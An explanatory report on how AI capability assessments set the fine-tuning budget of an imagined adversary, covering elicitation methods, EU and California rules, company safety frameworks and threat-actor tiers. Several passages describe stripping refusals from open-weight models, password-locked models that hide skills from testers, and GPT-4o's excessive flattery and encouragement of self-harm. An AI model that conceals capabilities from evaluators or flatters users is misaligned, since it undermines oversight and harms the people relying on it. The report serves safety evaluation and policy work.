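# Setting the Fine-Tuning Budget of an Assumed Adversary in AI Capability Assessments

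## What a fine-tuning budget is and why the assessor has to choose one

A capability assessment is a set of tests on an AI model, followed by expert analysis, to establish whether the model could help someone cause severe harm. Developers assess their most capable models this way, usually before release. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, includes in its definition help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. Before testing a model, assessors may train it further, as an adversary would. If they do, they have to decide how much the imagined adversary spends on that training, which is the fine-tuning budget.

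Assessment results inform decisions about safeguards and release. Many developers have published safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the policy requires safeguards or restraint. A developer whose model reaches a threshold may have to add protections, limit access to verified users, or keep the model off the market. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) gives the example of Anthropic withholding Mythos from the public because of the model's cyber capabilities.

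Thresholds often depend on uplift, the improvement in an actor's chance of success that comes from using the model. Experimenters can measure it directly by giving one group of novices the model and a control group only ordinary online resources, setting both groups the same technical task, and comparing success rates. Such trials are slow and expensive, so assessors more often rely on cheaper evidence, such as a comparison with an older model that they have already judged safe, or a test of one skill that domain experts regard as a bottleneck. Whichever method they use, assessors end up comparing a score with a cutoff.

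### Why testers modify the model

A capability assessment's score depends on the model and on how hard the testers worked to get it. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the full capability it has or can readily be given, by prompting, tools or fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* states that doing this well lets testers avoid underestimating what models can do. Fine-tuning, the most invasive of these methods, means training an already trained model further on a smaller, targeted set of data or tasks.

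Some experimental evidence supports going that far. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, describes language models built to reveal certain skills only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers tried to recover the skills without the password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting was enough, while steering (altering the model's internal activity as it runs) failed. On a code-writing task, with a concealment method the researchers had designed to resist elicitation, only fine-tuning worked. They recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it. The models were artificial and the researchers knew the skills were there, so the results don't show how often prompting misses a skill in an ordinary model, but they do show that prompting can miss a great deal.

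A more mundane problem is refusal. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and for open-weight models (those whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download) they have tended to report how often the model declines. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this practice studies the version the developer releases, which a determined attacker will change. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, found that their company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it would not answer, so the score gave no information about what the model knew.

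### Two methods of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. The trainer collects prompts with good responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. In symbols, training minimizes the average of −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the example answer y after the prompt x. Raising that probability from 1% to 10%, for instance, lowers the term from about 4.6 to 2.3. The formula is the same wherever the answers come from. Li and Liu (2026) stress in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the method can teach a model behaviour it would hardly ever have produced by itself if the examples contain that behaviour, but gives it no way to discover the behaviour if they don't. Most of the expense therefore tends to come from the examples.

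Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good outcomes. The trainer needs no example answers, only tasks and some way of scoring attempts, such as a program that checks whether the model's code runs. Language-model trainers usually add a penalty that holds the model near its starting point. Li and Liu give the consequence for any two possible responses, a and b:

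log [q(a)/q(b)] = log [p(a)/p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

Here p is the probability of a response before training, q its probability afterwards, R its reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose the good answer a starts out a thousand times less likely than the bad answer b. The first term on the right is then about −6.9, and a overtakes b only if the difference in reward, divided by β, exceeds 6.9. The equation describes the ideal end point of training. To get there, the model first has to produce the good answer by chance so that it can be rewarded. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the trainer has to run roughly a thousand attempts for each success. RL thus moves much of the cost from written answers to computing, which assessors count in GPU hours (one hour's use of one AI chip).

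### Removing refusals and adding skill

Wallace and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fine-tuning an adversary might do. Anti-refusal training makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise decline, while domain-specific capability training makes it better at the dangerous work itself. Anti-refusal training is much cheaper, and published research has repeatedly shown that people with a model's weights can undo its refusals at little cost. An assessor can therefore assume that almost any adversary can get the model to comply, so the size of the budget matters mainly for capability. A team that only turns off refusals before testing has assumed an adversary who spends nothing on making the model more capable.

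It is harder to say whether training adds a skill or brings out one the model already had. Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with finite sampling, search and training. Some behaviours are rare on a single try but dependable if the user can try a hundred times and check the results. Others require a chain of unlikely intermediate steps. Li and Liu reserve the word "elicitation" for training that makes behaviours within this set more likely, and call it "creation" when training enlarges the set. Assessors commonly use "elicitation" more broadly, for fine-tuning of either sort. On Li and Liu's account, the set depends partly on the computing budget, so any claim about what a model can already do assumes some budget.

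*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), a theoretical paper on what models learn from fine-tuning, calls it essential for capability evaluation to know whether the training surfaces latent capabilities or imparts new ones. The distinction seems to matter less for the verdict itself, since a weapon-builder gains as much from a newly taught skill as from a dormant one. It matters for predicting how much fine-tuning a skill will require. A dormant skill would probably need fewer examples than one the model lacks, so an assessor who knows which is at issue can better guess what a larger budget would achieve.

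### What the budget consists of

A fine-tuning budget has several components:

- Examples, or tokens, the fragments of text in which models read and write. For RL the equivalent is the number of tasks.
- Expert labour, meaning the hours of people who know the domain well enough to write, correct or grade the training material.
- GPU hours, both for the training itself and for the attempts that the model makes during RL.
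- Training runs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, number of steps and algorithm, and that the content of the dataset has a large effect. Nobody knows the best combination beforehand, so a team with fifty runs will usually do better than a team with one.
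- Staff and calendar time: the engineers who keep the training going, and the weeks or months before the adversary needs the result.

Money helps an adversary get all of these resources, but it can't fully replace them. Anyone with a credit card can rent GPU hours the same day. Expertise takes longer to acquire, because an adversary has to find the right people, judge whether to trust them, and persuade them to join something criminal, or else spend years learning the subject. Calendar time is also hard to buy. Each run teaches the team something about how to set up the next one, so ten times as many chips won't let the team learn in one run what would otherwise take ten. Some exchange between resources is possible. For example, stronger models can generate training answers, which replaces some of the expert writing with computing, but someone still has to be able to tell whether the answers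 are right.

There is little evidence on which component of the budget limits an adversary first. Casper and colleagues observe that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, those steps may take only minutes and tens of dollars, and they say it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining training data hinders adversaries. Wallace and colleagues, who had far more computing power, list the small size and patchy coverage of their expert-curated data among the reasons they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Zhang similarly treats an adversary's financial capacity, technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge and time horizon as separate attributes. A budget stated only in dollars does not specify the adversary's data, expertise or time.

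### One model, three budgets

The following example, with invented numbers, shows the difficulty. An assessor tests a model on laboratory troubleshooting questions and has set a pass mark of 60%, above which the model counts as having reached the capability threshold. With refusals removed and no other training, the model scores 41%. The assessor then fine-tunes it at three budgets, paying $100 per expert hour and $2 per GPU hour.

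| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 500 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Expert hours | 20 | 300 | 3,000 |
| GPU hours, all runs | 50 | 2,000 | 60,000 |
| Training runs | 1 | 8 | 40 |
| Calendar time | 1 week | 2 months | 9 months |
| Cost of experts and GPUs | $2,100 | $34,000 | $420,000 |
| Score | 44% | 53% | 64% |

On the same questions, the model scores below the threshold with the small or medium budget and above it with the large one. All three measurements are correct, so a verdict of "below threshold" is meaningful only when the assessor also reports how much the adversary is assumed to spend.

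The dollar total does not determine what an adversary can achieve either. Suppose an adversary has $420,000 but can find only the 300 expert hours of the medium budget. After paying for those, the adversary could rent 195,000 GPU hours, more than three times as many as the large budget contains. It is unclear whether that would get the model past 60%, since the extra GPU hours would be used on the same 5,000 examples.

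Every assessment assumes a fine-tuning budget, even if the assessor doesn't choose one. Testing the model exactly as released assumes a budget of zero. An adversary with unlimited funds could train a comparable model from scratch, so a test that assumes unlimited funds can't measure the harm from releasing this one. The Frontier Model Forum advises assessors to match their elicitation effort to what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives, and some rules and company policies now require a version of this. But Zhang finds that pre-release assessments routinely leave their assumptions about the adversary implicit or specify them inconsistently. The budget is then generally set by the time and money the testing team had.

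### Open-weight and closed models

The choice matters most for open-weight models. Once the weights are public, users can modify the model however they like on their own machines, and the developer cannot observe them or recall the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI cases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own computers. Outside evaluators then found the updated model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and in response OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss, whose larger version people were downloading more than three million times a month.

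Because released weights cannot be recalled, the assessor also has to consider what the budget will buy in later years. Chips get cheaper and fine-tuning methods improve, so a sum that buys too little skill in the month of release may buy enough two years later. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that assessors leave a margin for better techniques or treat their results as valid only for a limited period. When a result expires, the developer of a closed model can test again and add safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot add them to copies already released. Despite this, Casper and colleagues knew of just one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

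The question arises in fewer situations for closed models, whose developers keep the weights and give users access only through their own service. One is commercial fine-tuning, where the customer uploads training data and sees the resulting model's outputs but never holds its weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats this as a distinct form of attacker access. The provider can inspect the data and cap its quantity, which puts a limit on the adversary's budget that someone who downloads a model's weights does not face. The inspection is imperfect, however, and Casper and colleagues say that detecting disguised harmful training data is an open technical problem.

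Assessors also fine-tune closed models that offer no fine-tuning service, because users may reach similar capabilities by clever prompting, and the fine-tuned model gives an early estimate of how far they could get. In this case the budget does not correspond to anything the adversary buys, so any particular figure is harder to justify.

Theft is the remaining case. Someone who steals a closed model's weights, or an employee who misuses access to them, can do everything the user of an open-weight model can. Few outsiders could break into a leading developer, and those who could would probably have plenty of money, engineers and patience. An assessor who takes theft seriously should therefore assume a much larger fine-tuning budget than for a customer of a fine-tuning service.

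## What rules and company policies say about the adversary's resources

The relevant rules in the European Union and California do not set an amount of money, computing, data or time for the adversary. The EU text is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and the California text is SB 53, a 2025 statute that makes large developers publish their safety policies. Of the twelve company policies that Zhang surveyed, only the one from the start-up Magic gives such figures for the adversary.

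### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with large-scale cyberattacks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, is a voluntary way to comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a European Commission web page, says that developers who sign the Code can show compliance by following it, with less paperwork than developers who prove compliance by other means. In September 2026 the list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and Magic were not on the list, nor were DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both release open-weight models. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with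 an extra year for older models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so regulators have had little time to show how they interpret the text.

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to test their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that minimize the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and the risk that it deceives its testers. The example techniques include fine-tuning, prompting, tools and extra computing at test time. Signatories must also "at least" match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario, and match the context in which they expect people to use the model. The appendix applies to the full assessment before a release, but not to lighter tests during development.

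The appendix gives no figure for any component of the budget, so the adversary's resources have to come from the risk scenario, which the developer writes. Measure 2.2 of the Code requires "appropriate" scenarios, in appropriate number and detail, but does not require them to state what the actor can spend. The model in the earlier example scored 44% with the small budget and 64% with the large one, against a threshold of 60%. A developer could use the small budget for a scenario about a lone student and find the model below the threshold, or use the large budget for a scenario about a funded group and find it above, and in either case claim to have matched the relevant actor.

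The state-of-the-art requirement might force the first developer to spend more, since it applies whoever the actor is. How much more depends on what "state of the art" means for fine-tuning. If it means what developers commonly do, the requirement is weak, because developers of open-weight models rarely report hostile fine-tuning tests. If it means the best that anyone has done, OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss would set the standard for everyone. Both duties are only minimums, so a critic could always argue that a signatory should have spent more. The recitals soften this somewhat by making scrutiny proportionate to the risk and by allowing a less advanced method where it can conclusively rule the risk out.

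Appendix 3.4, on the resources of evaluation teams, comes closest to setting a number. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Evaluators also have to design the tests, fix errors, run everything and analyse the results in that time, so only part of it would be left for fine-tuning. The full 20 days would cover the one-week budget in the earlier example but not the two-month or nine-month budgets. A developer can make up part of the shortfall by running more training jobs in parallel than most adversaries could, but this doesn't replace what a team learns between successive runs. Appendix 3.4 also calls for "adequate" compute budgets and staffing, again without amounts.

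A developer that can't test at the adversary's full budget can instead account for the gap in the safety margin that Measure 4.1 requires. Signatories must apply this margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it should cover uncertainties that include under-elicitation and later capability improvements. The developer in the example could test only at the medium budget and lower its pass mark from 60% to 50%, so that the score of 53% counted as reaching the threshold. But the Code doesn't set the size of the margin, and a developer with no estimate of what a larger budget would add has little basis for choosing 50% over 55%.

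Signatories to the Code of Practice must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model before they put it on the market. The report must describe how they elicited the model's capabilities and what resources their testing teams had, so an official could roughly estimate the testing budget. It does not have to include the budget the developer assumes for the adversary, though a developer might volunteer this when describing its risk modelling or its assumptions about use. The public sees less, because the Code's final commitment has signatories publish only summarized versions of these reports, "as necessary" (reproduced in Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition).

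The Code is more explicit about theft. Measure 6.1 requires signatories to specify the threat actors that their security must withstand, including outside groups and insiders, and they must include this in their report to the AI Office. The Code does not require them to specify the actor whose fine-tuning the testers are imitating.

### California and the cost of being specific

SB 53 relies on the developer's own policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that policy, but that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

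The law probably gives developers a reason to avoid figures, since they decide what to promise. If a policy states that testers will spend $400,000 imitating an adversary and they spend $300,000, a regulator can easily prove the shortfall, but if the policy refers only to "well-resourced" actors, the regulator would struggle to show that the testers spent too little.

### How developers describe the adversary

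*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists full capability elicitation as a recurring element of company policies. An intention to elicit full capabilities doesn't set a fine-tuning budget unless the policy also describes the adversary and its resources.

Zhang copied out each phrase that described a threat actor from the policies of the twelve frontier developers that had published one by 21 April 2026. The survey covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The table gives the results for seven of the developers.

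| Developer and policy | Actors named for CBRN weapons | Actors named for cyberattacks | Amounts stated for the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 (April 2025) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background; experts; non-state actors; terrorists | Unilateral actors; professional hackers | None |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v3.1 (April 2026) | Individuals or groups with, for example, undergraduate science degrees; for novel weapons, moderately resourced expert-backed teams and better-resourced actors | None | None |
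| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework v3.0 (September 2025) | Low to medium resourced actors | Well-resourced state actors | None |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2.0 (April 2026) | Small cells of low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups of high skill | Human expert teams, as a comparison | None (one month or more, but for the expert teams' work) |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Medium-skilled people with a science education; PhD-level experts | From low-skilled actors to well-resourced experts | None |
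| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | People who are not subject experts | Moderately skilled actors with undergraduate-level understanding | None |
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy v1.0 (July 2024) | Non-experts and experts | Undergraduate-level computer scientist | Three months; $1 million of compute |

These developers describe the actor's education most concretely, and for resources they mostly use adjectives. None of the seven states how much training data or how many hours of expert help the actor could obtain. The two policies from 2026, Anthropic's and Meta's, are no more specific on this point than the older ones. Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework in March 2026, and the phrases Zhang took from it match those in the company's main policy.

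OpenAI's wording may change. Its main document on severe risks is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the EU Code and the California law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after concluding that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's critical level of cyber capability.

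Zhang found no description of any actor in the policies of three of the other five developers, Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, is the only developer in the survey that mentions fine-tuning in its description of the actor. It lists fine-tuning with prompting and tool use but gives no quantity. Zhang also notes that the developers with the fullest descriptions mostly make closed models, while major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published nothing comparable. Outsiders therefore know least about the assumed adversary for open-weight models, which are the easiest for adversaries to fine-tune.

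The adjectives used to describe an adversary's resources matter when a developer reports a borderline result. In February 2026, as Zhang recounts, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. An outsider can't tell whether such a program has ten engineers or two hundred, or how the testers' effort compared with the program's, so it is hard to judge how close the model was to the threshold.

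Some developers promise to match the adversary's effort. OpenAI, as quoted by Zhang, aims "to approximate the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", adjusted for the access those actors would have. An open-weight release should therefore call for more effort than a model behind an interface. Meta commits to modeling competent adversaries and considering their money, compute, restricted materials and laboratory access. These are sensible factors to include, but Meta's passage gives no amounts.

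Microsoft's commitment is the most useful of these for an assessor. Its policy calls for the resources applied to elicitation to be "extrapolated out to those available to actors", so testers may spend less than the adversary but must then estimate what the larger budget would achieve. That estimate requires measurements at more than one budget and a figure to extrapolate to. Microsoft describes its strongest cyber actor as "well-resourced and expert" but gives no budget in that description.

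Zhang argues that a test can only be realistic relative to a particular actor, so a promise of realism can't be checked until the developer describes that actor in some detail. One of Zhang's examples is the number of attempts. Testers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers reported about their tests, records the use of pass@5. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects the time and money an actor can sustain. If a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, pass@5 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and pass@100 is over 99%. Setting a fine-tuning budget requires the same kind of choice for the number of training examples, expert hours, GPU hours and runs.

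The survey is a master's project by one author. Zhang collected phrases that describe the actor, so the survey may omit figures given elsewhere in a policy, such as in a passage on testing procedure. Any such figure would still be of limited use, because a reader could not tell which adversary it applied to.

### Magic's three months and $1 million

A cyber threshold in Magic's 2024 policy concerns a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends "3 months and $1m in compute" and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

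At $2 per GPU hour, the rate in the earlier example, Magic's actor could rent 500,000 GPU hours with $1 million, about eight times as many as in the large budget. Using them all within three months would require running roughly 230 GPUs continuously. One person working full time for three months has only about 500 working hours, against 3,000 hours of expert labour in the large budget. It is doubtful that a single undergraduate-level person could use that much compute effectively for fine-tuning, because someone has to prepare the data or tasks and work out why each run fell short.

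The sentence also leaves open whether the actor would use the compute for fine-tuning, for running the existing model many thousands of times against a target, or for a mix of the two. Each of these would call for a different test. Magic gives no figures for data or staff, and none at all for the biological and chemical actors in its policy.

Even so, an assessor could design a test from this description. The team could give one capable but inexperienced engineer three months and the stated compute, or choose a cheaper approximation and explain it. An outsider could then object that the approximation assumed too many or too few resources. A description that says only "well-resourced" doesn't give outsiders enough detail to make that objection.

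### A grading of the policies

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the same twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. One criterion, which bears directly on the adversary's budget, is whether the company justifies the claim that its elicitation methods are comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential threat actors. It makes up 30% of its group's score and about 1.5% of the total grade.

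OpenAI scored 90% on it, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and G42, Google DeepMind and Meta scored 50%. Amazon scored 25%, and the other five developers, including Magic, scored zero.

The criterion rewards a commitment to test as hard as the adversary would, whether or not the developer describes that adversary. OpenAI made this commitment and got the top mark, although it left the adversary's resources vague. Magic was the only developer to give figures for those resources, but it scored zero because it did not make the commitment. An assessor needs both the commitment and a description of the adversary's resources to derive a budget.

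The scores are also limited evidence of what companies do in testing. Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. They acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgment and that companies' practice may differ from their documents. OpenAI's 90% therefore shows that its framework addresses matching threat actors, but it doesn't show how much the company spends on fine-tuning when it tests a model.

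Scores on related criteria were lower. No company scored above 50% for how it factors post-training enhancements into its capability assessments, and six of the twelve scored zero. These enhancements are the gains available from further work on a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning. The highest score for defining risk thresholds in numbers was 25%. These scores suggest that most policies leave the assessor to choose both the fine-tuning budget and the risk threshold.

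Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account. Commitments are often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do or tell whether it kept its word.

### Reasons for leaving the figures out

There are reasonable arguments against writing an amount into a law or policy. Prices change, so a figure such as Magic's $1 million would soon be out of date. The EU Code covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI, and a single budget would not suit all of these risks. A cyberattacker can often check automatically whether an attempt worked, whereas someone building a biological weapon may need scarce experts to judge the model's answers. Testers might also treat an official figure as a target and stop when they reached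 it, even if the model's score was still rising. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty.

These are good arguments against writing a permanent number into a rule, but they are much weaker against requiring each assessment to state what budget the testers assumed, when they set it and why. The developer could still change the budget for the next model, but the change would be visible. That matters because Stelling and colleagues found that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. In the earlier example, if a developer quietly replaced its large budget with its medium one, the model's score would fall from 64% to 53%, and it would pass without anyone outside the company knowing why.

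Zhang proposes that assessors set the adversary's profile before testing begins, as medical researchers register analysis plans before a trial. This would stop a team from choosing its budget after learning which one gives a convenient answer. It would also show outsiders what resources the developer assumed, which they need to know to check whether it followed the Frontier Model Forum's advice to match realistic adversaries.

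The other objection is that publishing details of dangerous-capability tests could help attackers. Zhang grants that secrecy may reduce this hazard, but notes that it also makes it harder to verify a test's quality independently or to compare results. Totals of examples, hours and dollars would be much less useful to an attacker than the contents of a harmful dataset or the training settings that worked best. RAND, a US research organization, has already published budgets, staffing and durations for the classes of attacker that might try to steal model weights.

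The difficult case is an open-weight model that crosses a threshold at a modest budget. If the weights are already public, an adversary would learn from an announcement of that result that the effort is worthwhile and roughly what it would cost. The EU arrangement seems sensible here because the AI Office receives the full report under the AI Act's confidentiality rules and the developer publishes at most a summary. Officials could then check the assumed budget without making it public. Researchers outside government, such as Zhang and the SaferAI team, would still have only the summary.

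## Choosing the adversary: novices, organized groups and states

Because the rules and most company policies don't specify the adversary's resources, an assessor has to describe the adversary before setting a fine-tuning budget. Assessors usually do this by choosing a threat-actor tier, a class of adversaries with similar skill and resources, such as novices, organized groups or states. Two published schemes attach numbers to such tiers. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, ranks attackers on a single scale, while Zhang rates them on six attributes. An assessor has to adapt either scheme, because RAND was concerned with model theft and Zhang discusses fine-tuning only in passing.

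### Five categories of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from leading AI companies, to work out how much protection a developer needs against thieves of different strength. Its researchers sorted attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions for the theft of training techniques.

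| Category | People | Time | Money, up to | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations, insiders |
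| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The examples are only illustrations, and an assessor should go by the figures. Novices fall roughly into OC1 and OC2, organized groups into OC3, and states into OC4 and OC5. The steps between categories are large, with the budget rising a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. The medium and large budgets in the earlier example, $34,000 and $420,000, both fall between those two categories, but only the larger one took the model above the threshold.

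All of these figures describe an attempt to steal a model's weights. The people are specialists in information security, intelligence gathering and physical operations, so their number is a poor guide to how many could prepare training data or keep a training run going. The money pays for the theft, and the categories include nothing for improving the model afterwards. RAND regards misuse of stolen weights as easy, since the thief needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. A gang that had spent its $1 million on the theft would need more money to fine-tune, while a state that had spent $10 million might hand the weights to a weapons programme with its own, much larger budget. RAND also excludes models whose weights are already public, because there is nothing left to protect. For an open-weight model, the categories therefore give only a rough idea of how large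 and how patient different attackers are.

It is also unclear whether the budget includes salaries. An OC4 operation has $10 million for 100 people over a year, or $100,000 each. If the $10 million has to pay them, almost nothing remains for computing, but if a government already employs them, nearly all of it could go to computing. RAND notes that one more attack costs a state far less than the full price of developing the capability, because the state reuses what it has built. Similarly, a state that already has AI researchers and chips would get more fine-tuning from a given sum of new money than a criminal group would.

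OC3 is a particularly mixed category, containing both criminal groups with up to $1 million and lone insiders, such as a senior researcher at the AI company, who have much less money but already have access to the model. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment. That makes sense for security but not for fine-tuning, since a disgruntled researcher may know more about training models than the whole criminal group but have only personal savings to spend on it.

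### Six attributes instead of one scale

Zhang's taxonomy, a master's capstone submitted at Tsinghua University in June 2026, preserves such differences. It draws on the OC categories and on research into terrorism, biological weapons and cyberattacks.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | S1 uses existing AI interfaces; S2 runs its own copy of a model; S3 builds tools and workflows around models; S4 changes a model's weights; S5 extends what the field can do |
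| Prior domain knowledge (P) | P1 none; P2 knows the concepts and can follow protocols; P3 has some specific expertise and can plan; P4 works and troubleshoots independently; P5 has mastery |
| Organizational capacity (C) | C1 one person or a cluster of up to four; C2 about four to twelve people with informal leadership; C3 twelve to thirty with defined roles; C4 thirty to 100 under central command; C5 over 100, with lasting institutional knowledge |
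| Operational infrastructure (I) | I1 public resources; I2 restricted or institutional access; I3 its own purpose-built facilities; I4 large, sustained facilities |
| Financial capacity (F) | F1 under $1,000; F2 $1,000 to $50,000; F3 $50,000 to $1 million; F4 $1 million to $10 million; F5 above $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | T1 under a day; T2 up to a week; T3 up to a month; T4 one to six months; T5 over six months |

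A full profile has one tier for each attribute, or a range of tiers where the assessor is unsure. There are 12,500 possible profiles without ranges, compared with five categories on the other scale.

An adversary's financial capacity limits the GPU hours in its fine-tuning budget, its domain knowledge limits the expert labour, and its time horizon limits how many training runs it can do in sequence. Its technical sophistication determines whether it can fine-tune at all, since changing a model's weights is an S4 capability. Zhang therefore suggests that a test for an S1 adversary might use only prompts, while a test for an S4 adversary could include fine-tuning. This cut-off is probably too sharp, because customers of a commercial fine-tuning service leave the engineering to the provider and need much less skill than S4 implies.

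The evidence for the time tiers is weaker than their precise boundaries suggest. For physical attacks, Zhang used a dataset of terrorism cases in the United States from 1980 to 2016. Only 272 of the 1,360 cases had usable dates, and Zhang divided their planning periods into quarters at 20, 95 and 285 days. The capstone also gives 20 to 95 days as the range of the middle half, which is inconsistent with those quarters, so assessors should check the original study before relying on the figures. For cyberattacks, the evidence is how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone noticed them, with a median of 14 days in 2025. This leaves out the preparation before the intrusion, when any fine-tuning would happen. Zhang acknowledges that the two datasets measure different phases and treats both as rough proxies.

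The taxonomy has had little testing. Zhang judged it complete against a published checklist, but did not check whether two assessors who read the same description of an adversary would choose the same tiers. The financial bands are also wide. In the earlier example, the small and medium budgets both fall in F2, but the model scored 44% with the small budget ($2,100) and 53% with the medium one ($34,000).

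A scheme from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, may suit fine-tuning better because, according to Zhang, it rates an adversary's ability to customize existing models separately from its ability to train new ones and its skill in biological research. However, the scheme covers only biological misuse.

### What past attackers spent

Zhang set the financial bands by looking for clusters in what attackers have spent, converted to 2026 dollars, and then compared the bands with current prices for computing, hacking tools and laboratories. Most of the evidence concerns cheap attacks. The main source, Oftedal's 2015 report *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), covers forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Nearly all cost less than $50,000, and Oftedal estimated that three quarters cost less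 than $10,000. At the bottom of the range, the man who stabbed the British politician Stephen Timms in 2010 spent at most $75.

Evidence for the upper bands is limited. Zhang places the September 11 attacks in F3, at roughly $900,000 for the one plot. F4 includes Conti, a ransomware gang that reportedly spent $6 million in one year on salaries, tools and services. F5 includes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that spent about $69 million developing the nerve agent sarin before attacking with it in 1995. The three amounts therefore cover different things. Zhang calls the top band preliminary because it has so few records.

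A terrorist might spend more than $10,000 on fine-tuning, even though three quarters of the European plots in these records cost less than that in total. Attackers decide how much to spend partly by choosing a method. The ICCT (2017), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, found that Islamic State and similar groups keep the cost of attacks low so that any supporter can afford to take part. Someone planning a stabbing has no use for another $50,000, so the low cost of a stabbing doesn't show how much its planner could have raised. A group that wants a weapon it cannot otherwise build has a reason to spend more, and Aum spent thousands of times as much as the typical European cell.

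Most capability thresholds concern weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure, so the plots in the European study are also the wrong comparison for them. The relevant precedents are the groups that attempted something on that scale, and there are too few of them to tell what such a group usually spends.

Some cases are also missing from the record because they stayed secret. RAND warns that an analysis of detected operations alone would underestimate what states can do, because most of their advanced operations never become public. Terrorist plots leave court files and bank records once police uncover them, so the record is probably more complete for small cells than for states.

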